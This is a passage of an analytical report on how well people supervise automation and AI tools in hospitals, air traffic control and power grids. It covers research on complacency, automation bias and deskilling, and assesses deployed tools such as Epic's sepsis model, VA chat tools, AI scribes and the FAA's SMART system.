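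This approach suits tools that handle separate cases, because a manufacturer can test each new version on a fixed set. If the new version makes no errors on 3,000 representative scans, the manufacturer can claim an error rate below one in 1,000. That may be good enough for a tool that marks scans for a radiologist to check. At 800 flight plans an hour, the same limit would allow NATS's software almost one error every 75 minutes on average.

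## Experiments on operators who rely on automation

EASA's suggestion that a fully checked AI tool may need no separate approval makes sense only if people can do the checking. For decades, psychologists have studied how well people supervise machines, mostly in simulators and with older kinds of automation.

### Bainbridge's argument

Automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder, as Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify. The operator gets whatever is left, which usually includes noticing that the automation has gone wrong and taking over from it.

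Taking over from automation requires skills that the operator no longer practices. An experienced plant operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. After years of watching an automated process, the expert may perform like a beginner and be unable to tell whether the output is swinging because of a fault in the plant or because of clumsy corrections. Something has usually already gone wrong when the operator takes over, so the job needs more skill than it did before automation.

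Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. An operator also needs a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this.

These losses may not appear at first. The people who supervised early automated plants had learned the work by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants relied on skills the next generation would never acquire. If that is right, a study done soon after automation is introduced will overstate its safety.

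Watching the automation is also hard. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. A plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. FirstEnergy's operators in Ohio did not notice when theirs failed. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a computer weighs more information than a person can, and faster, the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

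Bainbridge's paper contains few measurements and deals mainly with industrial plants, so it is more useful as a source of predictions than as evidence. It also covers several problems that people often confuse. Complacency means failing to watch the automation closely enough to catch its failures. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it, or to overlook problems because the machine didn't flag them. The two overlap, and both can appear within minutes in someone whose skills are intact. Deskilling takes longer, and a person can't recover a lost skill just by paying attention.

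### Missing what the automation misses

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993) reports an early experiment on complacency. Forty people each spent four 30-minute sessions on a simple PC-based flight simulator. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants had to catch those themselves.

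For some people, the automated routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, people using the steady automation were substantially worse than the others at catching what it missed. The steady group included people whose automation performed badly the whole time, so people may become complacent about even a mediocre machine if its performance never changes.

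When monitoring was the only task, people did it very well with either kind of automation. This may not contradict Bainbridge's claim about attention, because each session lasted only half an hour, the limit Bainbridge gave. Malfunctions were also probably much more frequent than in a real control room, since the researchers needed enough of them to measure. The result for people who had other tasks as well is more relevant to real work, because controllers talk to pilots and grid operators phone field crews while their software monitors for problems.

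Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified controllers in a simulation of "Free Flight", a plan for pilots and controllers to share decisions. The controllers performed better and with less mental effort when they had a reliable aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft. In a second experiment the aid was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without it.

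The controllers could evidently still find such a conflict by hand, so the problem was probably attention rather than lost skill. The finding concerns a single conflict in a simulator, but it exposes a gap in the FAA's rule that controllers must evaluate each ERAM alert. The rule protects against false alarms but not against conflicts the software misses, because those produce no alert to evaluate.

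### Following bad advice

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that people using imperfect decision aids make errors of omission, where they miss a danger because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, where they act on the machine's wrong advice. It found these errors among both experts and beginners, and in both teams and individuals. It concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that simple practice does not cure complacency.

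The result for teams matters because hospitals and control rooms rely on second checks. A pharmacist who reviews a doctor's order is a strong safeguard if the pharmacist judges the order independently, but if both have read the same AI recommendation, they may make the same mistake.

Randomized trials with doctors also show automation bias. Doctors made less accurate diagnoses when researchers gave them deliberately wrong AI advice. These trials mostly used written cases or stored images, so the doctors could not question or examine a patient. Doing so might have led some of them to doubt the advice.

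People can also rely on a machine too little, as doctors do when they ignore correct drug warnings. Bainbridge describes an experiment by Ephrath in which a computer aid worsened overall performance because the operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. An AI tool can therefore do harm even if nobody follows its advice.

### The flying skills that fade

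Airline pilots have used advanced automation for decades, so they offer some of the best evidence on deskilling. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. The pilots flew a full simulator with different amounts of automation. A second pilot carried out routine requests but offered no other help.

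The pilots' hand-eye skills had lasted well. Only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes flew without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. Yet when flying that way, the 16 pilots mostly stayed on course and at the right altitude and speed.

Flying with some automation was sometimes harder than flying with none. During a missed approach, an abandoned landing followed by a climb, pilots had 32 speed assignments in each condition. They were off by more than 10 knots on 12 of them when they steered by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on, but on only two when they also turned off the flight director. Casner and colleagues thought the fast-paced climb may have overwhelmed the pilots' skills. They also suspected that, elsewhere in the flight, pilots did not fully understand the automatic throttle when the autopilot was off.

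The pilots' mental skills had declined more. A flight management computer normally tracks the route and decides when to start each new leg. The researchers took it away, so the pilots had to navigate with radio beacons and paper charts. All 16 had learned to do this early in their training, but none still practiced it.

| Task without the flight management computer | Pilots who made a significant error, out of 16 |
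|---|---|
| Tune in the radio beacon | 1 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 |
| Recognize the point for breaking off the landing | 7 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Fly the published heading after breaking off | 6 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. The others could still work the radio equipment, but they lost track of where they were or what came next. Four pilots read a new altitude aloud from the chart but did not descend to it.

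The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings for instrument faults and then introduced three faults. When an altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 12 drifted more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. Five of the 12 had not checked the other altimeters. In the last test every airspeed reading was false, and 15 pilots slowed down enough to set off the stall warning. Half the pilots solved the problem after no more than two stall warnings, but the others had between four and 13.

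About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, the pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent when they flew by hand on basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, but with only 16 pilots, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.8.

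This fits the idea that pilots lose their navigation skills when they stop following what the computer is doing. But easily distracted pilots might make more errors even if they had never used automation. The study also didn't test the same pilots earlier or compare them with pilots who had flown without automation, so it can't show how much skill they had lost.

Older research supports the distinction between the two kinds of skill. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots and tested them again after four months without flying. Casner and colleagues report that the pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, but their memory for procedures and similar mental skills had deteriorated significantly. Aviation rules reflect this difference. Pilots can go almost two years without flying and still be allowed to fly by sight without passengers, but the limit for flying on instruments is six months.

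Controllers and grid operators do mostly mental work. They track a changing situation, remember the next step and interpret unusual readings. If the results for pilots carry over, these are the skills that fade fastest.

### The argument over higher degrees of automation

The trade-off that Bainbridge described should get worse as machines take over more of a task. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments tested for it. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the meta-analysis, summarizes the findings. While the automation functioned, people with more of it performed better and had less work. When it failed, they performed worse and understood the situation less well.

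The meta-analysis ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated. It then calculated a rank correlation, which would be 1 if more automation always meant better performance and −1 if it always meant worse. The average was 0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for doing the task by hand after the automation failed. These correlations measure how consistently performance rose or fell with more automation, not by how much, because the method counted only whether a difference was statistically significant.

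The losses seemed largest when the automation moved from analyzing information to choosing an action. Among experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a failure was −0.90. This figure comes from at most six experiments, so it is very imprecise. But it suggests that an AI tool that shows a grid operator that a power line is close to its limit may be safer than one that also names the switch to open, because the operator still has to work out what to do.

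Critics doubt that any of this applies to experts. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments tested people who were not students. One of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Another was Metzger and Parasuraman's study of controllers. The meta-analysis scored it as showing no effect on any of six measures, although Metzger and Parasuraman had reported that controllers detected one conflict better without the faulty aid. The averages evidently depend heavily on how the analysts scored each study.

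The same critics, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), then tested licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, the crews carried out realistic procedures by hand or with software that did varying amounts of the work. With more automation, the crews scored higher on awareness of the situation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. They also did no worse when something failed.

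Wickens and colleagues replied that a valve in the plant failed while the software kept working, so a better aid might well help crews handle the fault. The awareness measure recorded whether operators knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew the current values. Each condition had only eight crews, perhaps too few to reveal a difference. The operators' own ratings also suggested that they felt less involved as the automation increased.

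The point about the valve is convincing, because a test of how people cope when their software fails has to include a software failure. But it defends the lumberjack effect against only one experiment, and evidence about experts is still missing. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still unclear how far the effect applies to complex real work.

None of the 18 experiments tested grid operators, and only one tested air traffic controllers. Among those tested, the nuclear crews are the most similar to grid operators, since both supervise large physical systems through software, but their experiment did not measure what happens when that software gives wrong advice. Predictions that AI will make grid operators complacent or less skilled are therefore extrapolated from experiments on students, pilots and doctors.

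### Colonoscopy after AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence of deskilling from modern AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the colon that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor works. The researchers studied how well doctors who regularly used such software did without it.

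According to Reiss, in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, the study covered four Polish centers between September 2021 and March 2022. The centers began using AI in late 2021, and then did some colonoscopies with it and some without. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI after its introduction to those done before.

Before they began using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. After they began using it, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they did without it. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop. If the true drop is 6 points, about one patient in 17 would have had an adenoma found before but not after. The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

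The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI during those months, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, urged caution for this reason in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). If the doctors became busier, for example, that alone might have led them to find fewer adenomas.

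Even if AI was the cause, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. These doctors had used AI for a few months at most, and experts seldom forget how to recognize something that quickly. They may have got used to waiting for the software to mark a spot and searched less actively, which would be closer to complacency. Fortune reported that Romańczyk suspected over-reliance explained part of the result. The difference matters because a habit of waiting might disappear soon after a hospital removes the software, while a lost skill would take retraining. Testing the same doctors again after several months without AI would help distinguish the two.

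By contrast, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* interprets a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring sign that doctors learned from using similar software. This is plausible, since software that keeps pointing out growths a doctor has overlooked could train the doctor to spot them. Whether doctors gain or lose skill may depend on whether they search the image themselves before they look at the marks.

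A randomized trial could settle much of this. Some centers would get the software immediately and others a year later, and researchers would compare how well doctors in the two groups performed without it. The comparison would also reveal any change that affected all the centers, such as a rise in the number of patients.

### People who learn the job with AI

Everyone in the Polish study had learned to do colonoscopies without AI. Bainbridge worried that the next generation might never learn to work unaided, and there is less evidence about such people. In a randomized trial by Shen and Tamkin (2026), programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant did worse on a test of what they had learned.

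Because the assignment was random, this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the colonoscopy comparison. But the experiment measured learning over only a short exercise, and a programmer who has the assistant every day may never need to pass such a test. Trainee controllers, however, have to keep aircraft apart when the equipment fails, and they can't look up how to do it while the aircraft are converging.

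Bainbridge's explanation of why such learning fails still seems reasonable. People come to understand a process by trying things and seeing whether they work. Someone who follows a computer's instructions gets little of that practice and reacts more slowly than someone who worked out the steps alone.

### Which countermeasures work

The most common remedy is to tell people to stay alert, but experiments give little reason to expect this to help much. Training on how automation can fail may help more if people experience a failure during the training instead of only hearing about it. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis trained people this way, so the meta-analysis provides no evidence on how well such training works.

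Official guidance often recommends that operators maintain their manual skills. Bainbridge suggested letting them control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or having them practice on a simulator where that is impractical. A very simple simulator can be enough for basic skills, but practicing fast reactions requires a realistic one.

The evidence that practice maintains skills is mixed. Casner and colleagues recommend it for navigation and for diagnosing faults, and cite earlier research suggesting that computer-based simulators can maintain such skills. But seven of their 16 pilots said their airline at least sometimes had them practice dealing with puzzling instrument readings, and those seven did no better than the others when the instruments failed, perhaps because the airlines rehearsed the same few faults each time. The Polish doctors were also still doing some colonoscopies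 without AI, but this was not enough to prevent the drop in detection in those procedures, whatever caused it.

Bainbridge anticipated part of the problem when she pointed out that trainers can't simulate a fault nobody has thought of. Training for rare emergencies therefore has to teach general ways of working out what is wrong, because operators who learn only to follow written procedures will have trouble when none fits.

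Changing the job has somewhat better support. In the 1993 experiment, people caught failures very well when they had nothing else to do. A control room could give one person the sole task of checking an AI tool during a risky period, and replace that person every half hour. This would be expensive, and nobody could keep it up for years for a fault that may never occur. People in the same experiment also watched more closely when the automation's reliability kept changing, but making a tool worse on purpose is a poor solution because, as Bainbridge warned, operators would stop trusting it.

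Limiting what the automation does also has some support, from the comparison of automation that analyzes information with automation that chooses actions. But the meta-analysis found that people did better with more automation as long as it worked. A utility that leaves the choice of remedy to its operators will probably get slower or poorer decisions on ordinary days but better ones when the automation fails.

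Two other popular ideas are to display the AI's confidence and to have people record their own answer before they see the AI's. None of the control-room and cockpit experiments described above tested either idea. A confidence score would help only if it were usually low when the AI was wrong, but a model can give a high score on an input unlike anything in its training data. Recording an answer first would keep people thinking, which Casner's pilots had apparently stopped doing. But it also restores much of the work the tool was supposed to save, and in Ephrath's experiment extra work made performance worse. It seems better suited to a doctor reading scans than to a controller with a minute to separate two aircraft.

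Automation can also be easier to supervise if its failures are obvious. Bainbridge observed that an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large for the controller to handle. The operator then has to take over without warning. Designers can reduce this danger by making the controller report when it is compensating more than usual, which doesn't require the operator to pay closer attention.

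### When a skill is worth losing

Losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it again. Protective relays disconnect a faulty power line in a fraction of a second, and no utility worries that its operators can't do this by hand. Bainbridge thought that failures which develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if designers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

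For slower tasks, the answer depends on how often people have to work without the automation. Suppose it improves results by an amount g in each case where it is available, and the loss of skill makes them worse by an amount l in each case where it is not. If it is unavailable in a share p of cases, the gains and losses are equal when:

(1 − p) × g = p × l, so p = g ÷ (g + l)

If l is the 6-point drop from the Polish study and AI raised detection by 2 points whenever doctors used it, patients as a group would be better off as long as doctors had the AI for more than three-quarters of colonoscopies. The 2-point gain is only an illustration, and a hospital would need to measure its own.

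Control rooms are at the other extreme. At the 99.99 percent run-time that ReliabilityFirst cites for grid control systems, the software is down for one hour in 10,000. To cancel out the software's benefit, each hour without it would have to do about 10,000 times as much damage as an ordinary hour with it does good. Most outages do far less damage than that, because the grid keeps running and the software soon comes back. An outage that leads to a regional blackout could easily do more.

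This calculation assumes that people know when the automation has stopped working. If it fails silently, as the alarms did in Ohio, they need enough skill to notice that its output is wrong, even if they never expect to do the task themselves. For example, a utility could let its operators forget how to calculate power flows by hand, but they would still need to recognize an implausible result.

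## AI tools already in use in the three sectors

Hospitals, the FAA and grid operators now use AI in their daily work, so some evidence comes from real workplaces as well as simulators. Most tools handle paperwork or give advice. The closed-loop tools run in simulation or on equipment outside the main control rooms.

| Tool | What it does | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis model | Scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis | Advisory |
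| VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat | Draft notes and summarize records for VA clinicians | Paperwork, bordering on advisory |
| AI scribes | Listen to a visit and draft the doctor's note | Paperwork |
| SMART | Suggests routes and departure times to FAA traffic managers | Advisory |
| Project Bluebird | Gives instructions to simulated aircraft | Closed-loop, in simulation only |
| Solar and demand forecasts | Predict supply and demand for grid control rooms | Advisory |
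| Genie | Searches reports of equipment outages in California | Paperwork |
| Autobidder | Trades power and operates grid batteries | Closed-loop |

### A sepsis model that missed most cases

Epic, which supplied Central Norway's record system, also supplies hospitals with a model that predicts sepsis. Every 15 minutes it calculates a score from data already in the patient's record, such as vital signs and laboratory results. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it with little independent evidence of how well it worked.

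Wong and colleagues (2021) provided some in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. At an alert level within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, including 843 of those with sepsis:

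share of sepsis cases caught = 843 ÷ 2,552 = 33%

share of alerts that were right = 843 ÷ 6,971 = 12%

Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and the model would still have missed 1,709 cases. Doctors gave timely antibiotics to most of the sepsis patients it identified. An alert could have sped up treatment for the other 183, who were about 7 percent of all patients with sepsis.

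Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it and that the researchers had not. But choosing a different alert level would only have traded missed cases for false alarms. The AUC, a measure that does not depend on the alert level, is the chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. Epic had told hospitals to expect 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues measured 0.63.

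Later work at Michigan suggests that even 0.63 overstated the model's performance. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) counted only the scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, such as ordering a blood test for infection. Those scores predicted sepsis about as well as chance. The model had apparently relied on orders doctors placed because they already suspected sepsis, so it would be little help to a doctor who did not yet suspect it.

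A weak model can still be useful if a hospital organizes its response well. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, randomly chose whether staff would see the sepsis alerts for each emergency patient. The alerts went to pharmacists as well as doctors. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) found that the median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without. The trial had only about 600 patients, all in one emergency department. An early warning has more to add there than on a ward, because many patients arrive before anyone has assessed them.

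Epic released a second version in 2022 that relies less on doctors' antibiotic orders and that hospitals can train on their own patients' data. These changes address the main criticisms, but local training means that hospitals no longer share one model. A good result in Michigan would be weak evidence that a version trained in Texas works, so each hospital has to run its own test. Outside researchers have published fewer tests of this version than of the first.

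### Chat tools in VA hospitals

VA gives staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, that they may use with patient information. A clinician enters text from a patient's record or visit with an instruction, and the tool returns a draft note or summary. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that staff had shared 135 instructions through an internal app. Inspectors classified 79 as clinical: 56 for writing notes, 17 for summarizing and six for other purposes. VA could not measure how many clinicians used the tools this way.

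Federal policy requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, which includes AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect health or safety. VA put its pilot of an AI scribe in this category, so it had to test the scribe before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor its performance, train its users and collect their feedback. VA did not put the chat tools in the category, so these requirements did not apply to them, even though most of the clinical instructions that staff had shared were for much the same work as the scribe does.

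VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and said that users were responsible for checking the results. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text, some of which may be false. One leader said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". A memo from the White House budget office had told agencies both to remove needless barriers to AI and to match their safeguards to the risk, so both the VA leaders and the inspectors could cite it.

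To show how often such tools make mistakes, the inspectors cited a study by Asgari and colleagues of AI-written clinical notes. About 1.5 percent of sentences contained invented information, and 44 percent of those inventions were major, meaning they could have affected diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. In a note of 20 sentences, if errors fall at random, the chance of at least one major invention is:

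1 − (1 − 0.015 × 0.44)^20 ≈ 12%

That is about one in eight notes before anyone checks them. The AI also omitted 3.5 percent of the sentences with relevant information, and 17 percent of those omissions were major. VA's error rates could be higher or lower, because they depend heavily on how the clinician words the instruction. VA did not centrally evaluate the instructions or the results.

VA's National Center for Patient Safety had almost no part in introducing the tools. The center's AI lead told inspectors about one meeting with VA's digital health office and unsuccessful attempts to contact it.

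The reporting system for errors and near misses receives about 180,000 reports a year. Inspectors searched it for mentions of AI and found none, but this is very weak evidence that the tools are safe, because the system had no category for AI and AI-drafted notes were not labeled. The center's AI lead said staff might file a report under what happened to the patient without identifying the tool's role.

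The inspectors documented a risk but no patient injuries. They used Copilot Chat themselves to review interview transcripts and other documents. Colleagues vetted their prompts beforehand, and the inspectors checked the output against the originals. Doctors could follow the same procedure, but those with many patients waiting have less time to check the output.

VA started to respond before the final review came out. After a preliminary warning in January 2026, it added someone from the patient safety center to a committee that assesses AI. The center also planned to add an AI category to the reporting system that VA shares with the Defense Department. VA's Under Secretary for Health agreed in principle to define the allowed clinical uses, and agreed fully to track AI-related errors and to consider applying the scribe's safeguards to the chat tools. VA's plans include tests before deployment,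 continued monitoring and penalties for misuse.

The target date for all of this is April 2027, 15 months after the warning, and the tools are changing in the meantime. Neither could search the web when the inspectors studied them, but VA has since turned on web search for Copilot Chat, so earlier tests of that tool may no longer apply.

### Randomized trials of AI scribes

AI scribes have better evidence behind them than most tools in hospitals. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two scribes or to none. The two-month trial covered about 72,000 visits. Doctors using the Nabla scribe cut their time on notes by 9.5 percent compared with doctors who had no scribe. Doctors using Microsoft's product saved no significant amount of time.

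A typical note had taken about four and a half minutes, so Nabla saved less than half a minute per note. But doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the saving was probably larger in those visits.

Afshar and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller trial in Wisconsin with 66 clinicians and a third product, Abridge. All the clinicians eventually got the scribe, but the researchers randomized when each group started. They spent about 30 minutes less per day on documentation and reported less burnout. It is unclear why the Wisconsin saving looks so much bigger, because the trials differed in their products, clinicians and methods of measuring time.

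There is less evidence about errors. Doctors in Los Angeles said that clinically significant inaccuracies turned up "occasionally", most often omissions, and the trial recorded one mild safety event. This evidence comes mainly from the doctors themselves, who cannot report omissions they overlook. Omissions are harder to spot than false statements because nothing on the page looks wrong. To measure errors properly, researchers would need to compare random samples of signed notes, written with and without scribes, with recordings of the visits. Doctors' unaided notes contain errors too, so without that comparison nobody can say whether scribes make records more or less accurate.

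Both trials were also too short to show deskilling. To write a note, a doctor has to decide what mattered in the visit, and a trainee who has always had a scribe may get less practice at that. The Polish colonoscopy study provides little evidence on this because it concerns finding growths in an image.

The clearest failure in health care has been poor verification. Hospitals relied on the sepsis model before outsiders had tested it, and VA let clinicians use chat tools that it had not tested for clinical work. Problems with integration have been less visible. VA's chat tools are separate from its record system, which limits the damage a faulty connection could do, but the finished text enters the record system with no sign of where it came from. If VA later discovered that one tool often left out allergies, it could not find the affected notes.

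### The FAA's planning software

In June 2026 the FAA hired Air Space Intelligence (ASI), a startup, to supply two products for its national command center, which manages the flow of air traffic across the country. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) describes the first, Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), as the center's new technological backbone. The second, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), is an addition to FMDS that predicts congestion and suggests routes and departure times. The 12-year contract is worth $875 million, according to *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

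The FAA's SMART system combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and the number of controllers on duty. The FAA currently closes airspace around storms in large rectangles, although storms are irregular and often have gaps that aircraft could fly through. SMART forecasts where those gaps will be. According to *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026), specialists at an office near Washington study the software's output and send suggestions to the command center, which passes them to controllers. The controllers can accept or ignore them.

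People therefore make the decisions, using the software's calculations. The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* calls the software a "planning layer" that works beside existing systems, and says that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called it essentially "dumb AI". Someone familiar with ASI's work described the project to reporters in much grander terms, as "an entire new central nervous system" (Pawlyk, 2026, *DOT awards AI contract for air traffic control modernization*).

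Both descriptions are partly true. If SMART stopped tomorrow, traffic managers could go back to planning as they did in the summer of 2026. But the command center is meant to depend on FMDS. Because FMDS replaces core software and adds AI, it carries the integration risks of the older modernization programs as well as the risks of AI.

SMART began operating around three Washington-area airports on September 21, 13 weeks after the FAA announced the contract. On June 16 an FAA adviser promised a "bounded introduction" limited to traffic at 24,000 feet and above, and said key details of what the software would do still had to be defined, according to the Centre for Aviation's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026). ASI already sold software to airlines, which helps explain the speed, but the FAA has to balance every operator's flights rather than plan one airline's.

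The FAA expanded SMART to all 22 en route centers on November 10, after 50 days of the Washington trial. Members of Congress had written in an October letter that they understood the trial to be a 90-day evaluation before any national rollout (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026).

### What the FAA has shown about SMART

The FAA has published some results. By November 10, SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each, according to Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*. In total:

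180 flights × 10 minutes = 30 hours

That saving is real, but it comes from fewer than four flights a day, and the average covers only flights that changed route. To judge the tool, one would need to know how many suggestions controllers rejected and why, how many accepted ones made a flight longer or moved congestion somewhere else, and how many of the 180 reroutes traffic managers would have found anyway. The figures also measure efficiency, not safety. Even if none of the 180 reroutes had caused a problem, that record would support only the claim that fewer than about one reroute in 60 causes one.

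Evidence of testing is harder to find. The signers of the October letter said they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports, and that frontline staff had learned of the launch only days beforehand or not at all. On November 24, two weeks after the national rollout, 24 House Democrats wrote that they still had no substantive evidence that the FAA had validated the system, and asked for an answer by November 30. The FAA declined to comment to Reuters and said it would reply to the lawmakers directly.

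Most of these critics belong to the opposition party, and the FAA may have done tests that it hasn't published. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that one skeptic, Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, said a conversation with FAA head Bryan Bedford had eased some of his worries. But a private conversation can't replace a test report, which others could check.

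The October letter also asked whether the FAA had classified SMART as high-impact AI, the category at issue in VA's hospitals. The federal memo lists AI in "traffic control systems" as an example. The FAA could argue that SMART plans traffic but does not control it, much as VA's leaders argued that a chat tool is like a search engine. If an agency can avoid the safeguards by describing its tool modestly, the category won't cover many advisory tools.

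The lawmakers cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace of the rollout. These allegations matter for verification because staff who fear for their jobs are less likely to report the tool's mistakes. *FAA Seeks Ownership Stake in Air Traffic AI Contractor* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA was also negotiating for a possible ownership stake in ASI. With that stake, the FAA would profit from the success of a tool it already operates and oversees for safety. House Democrats have asked GAO for an audit, which would give the public an assessment from outside the FAA.

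The nationwide ground stop came three days after the expansion, and many people suspected SMART. *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) quotes Duffy as saying that evening that there was "no possible way" SMART was involved, because it does not connect to ERAM or to STARS, the software that controllers near airports use. Investigators were still looking for the cause at the time, but everything that came out later about the device in Arkansas supports his statement.

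SMART's separation from ERAM is probably its best safeguard, because a fault in SMART cannot corrupt the flight data on a controller's screen. But some of SMART's 200 incoming data streams will sometimes be late or wrong, and it can then produce a bad plan, much as MISO's state estimator produced bad results in 2003 when it had the wrong status for a line.

A recommendation also passes through several people before it affects a flight, and each may assume that someone earlier has checked it. No integration failure or loss of skill is publicly known so far, but a few weeks of national use is too short a time to expect either. A log of every recommendation and what people did with it would let the FAA check whether controllers accept bad recommendations as readily as good ones. The lawmakers asked whether the FAA keeps such a log.

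Other AI work at the FAA is at an earlier stage. Palantir, which lost the competition for SMART, is helping the agency look for patterns behind close calls on runways. In November 2026, Deloitte won a $488 million FAA modernization contract. *Deloitte wins $488M FAA modernization challenge contract* (Wilkers, 2026) describes it as part of a push toward cloud computing, automated workflows and AI. The contract indicates where the FAA is spending its money, but automated workflows are far from automated control of aircraft.

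According to Michael McCormick, a former FAA airspace manager, no other country has a working tool like SMART. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, is testing one.

### Britain's simulated controllers

Project Bluebird goes much further than SMART because its AI does the controller's job. NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter run the project with public funding. They have built a digital twin, a simulation of British airspace based on records of real flights. AI agents tell simulated aircraft to climb, descend, turn or change speed, and the aircraft follow these instructions, so the AI is closed-loop but controls no real flights.

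The digital twin allows for uncertainty by varying how its aircraft behave, based on the records. Two aircraft of the same type can climb at different rates, depending on their weight and how the pilots fly them. An agent that has learned from perfectly predictable aircraft might leave too little space between real ones.

Testing these agents is difficult because controllers often disagree about the best way to handle the same traffic. Counting losses of separation is not enough, since an agent could keep aircraft apart by sending them on needlessly long detours. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control with a Regulated Assessment Framework* describes how Bluebird adopts the method Britain already uses for trainee controllers. The agents face exercises from the certified simulator course, and expert instructors help grade their performance.

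This is more informative than a score that the developers invent, because instructors can mark an agent down for a plan that works but leaves no margin. But it can't show that an agent is safe to use. Examiners can pass a trainee after a modest number of exercises because they know enough about people to assume that someone who handles 20 situations sensibly won't do something bizarre in the 21st. They can't assume that about a learned model, so ten hours of perfect exercises would show only that it fails less often than about once every three hours. Trainees who pass also spend months handling live traffic under supervision before they are allowed to work alone.

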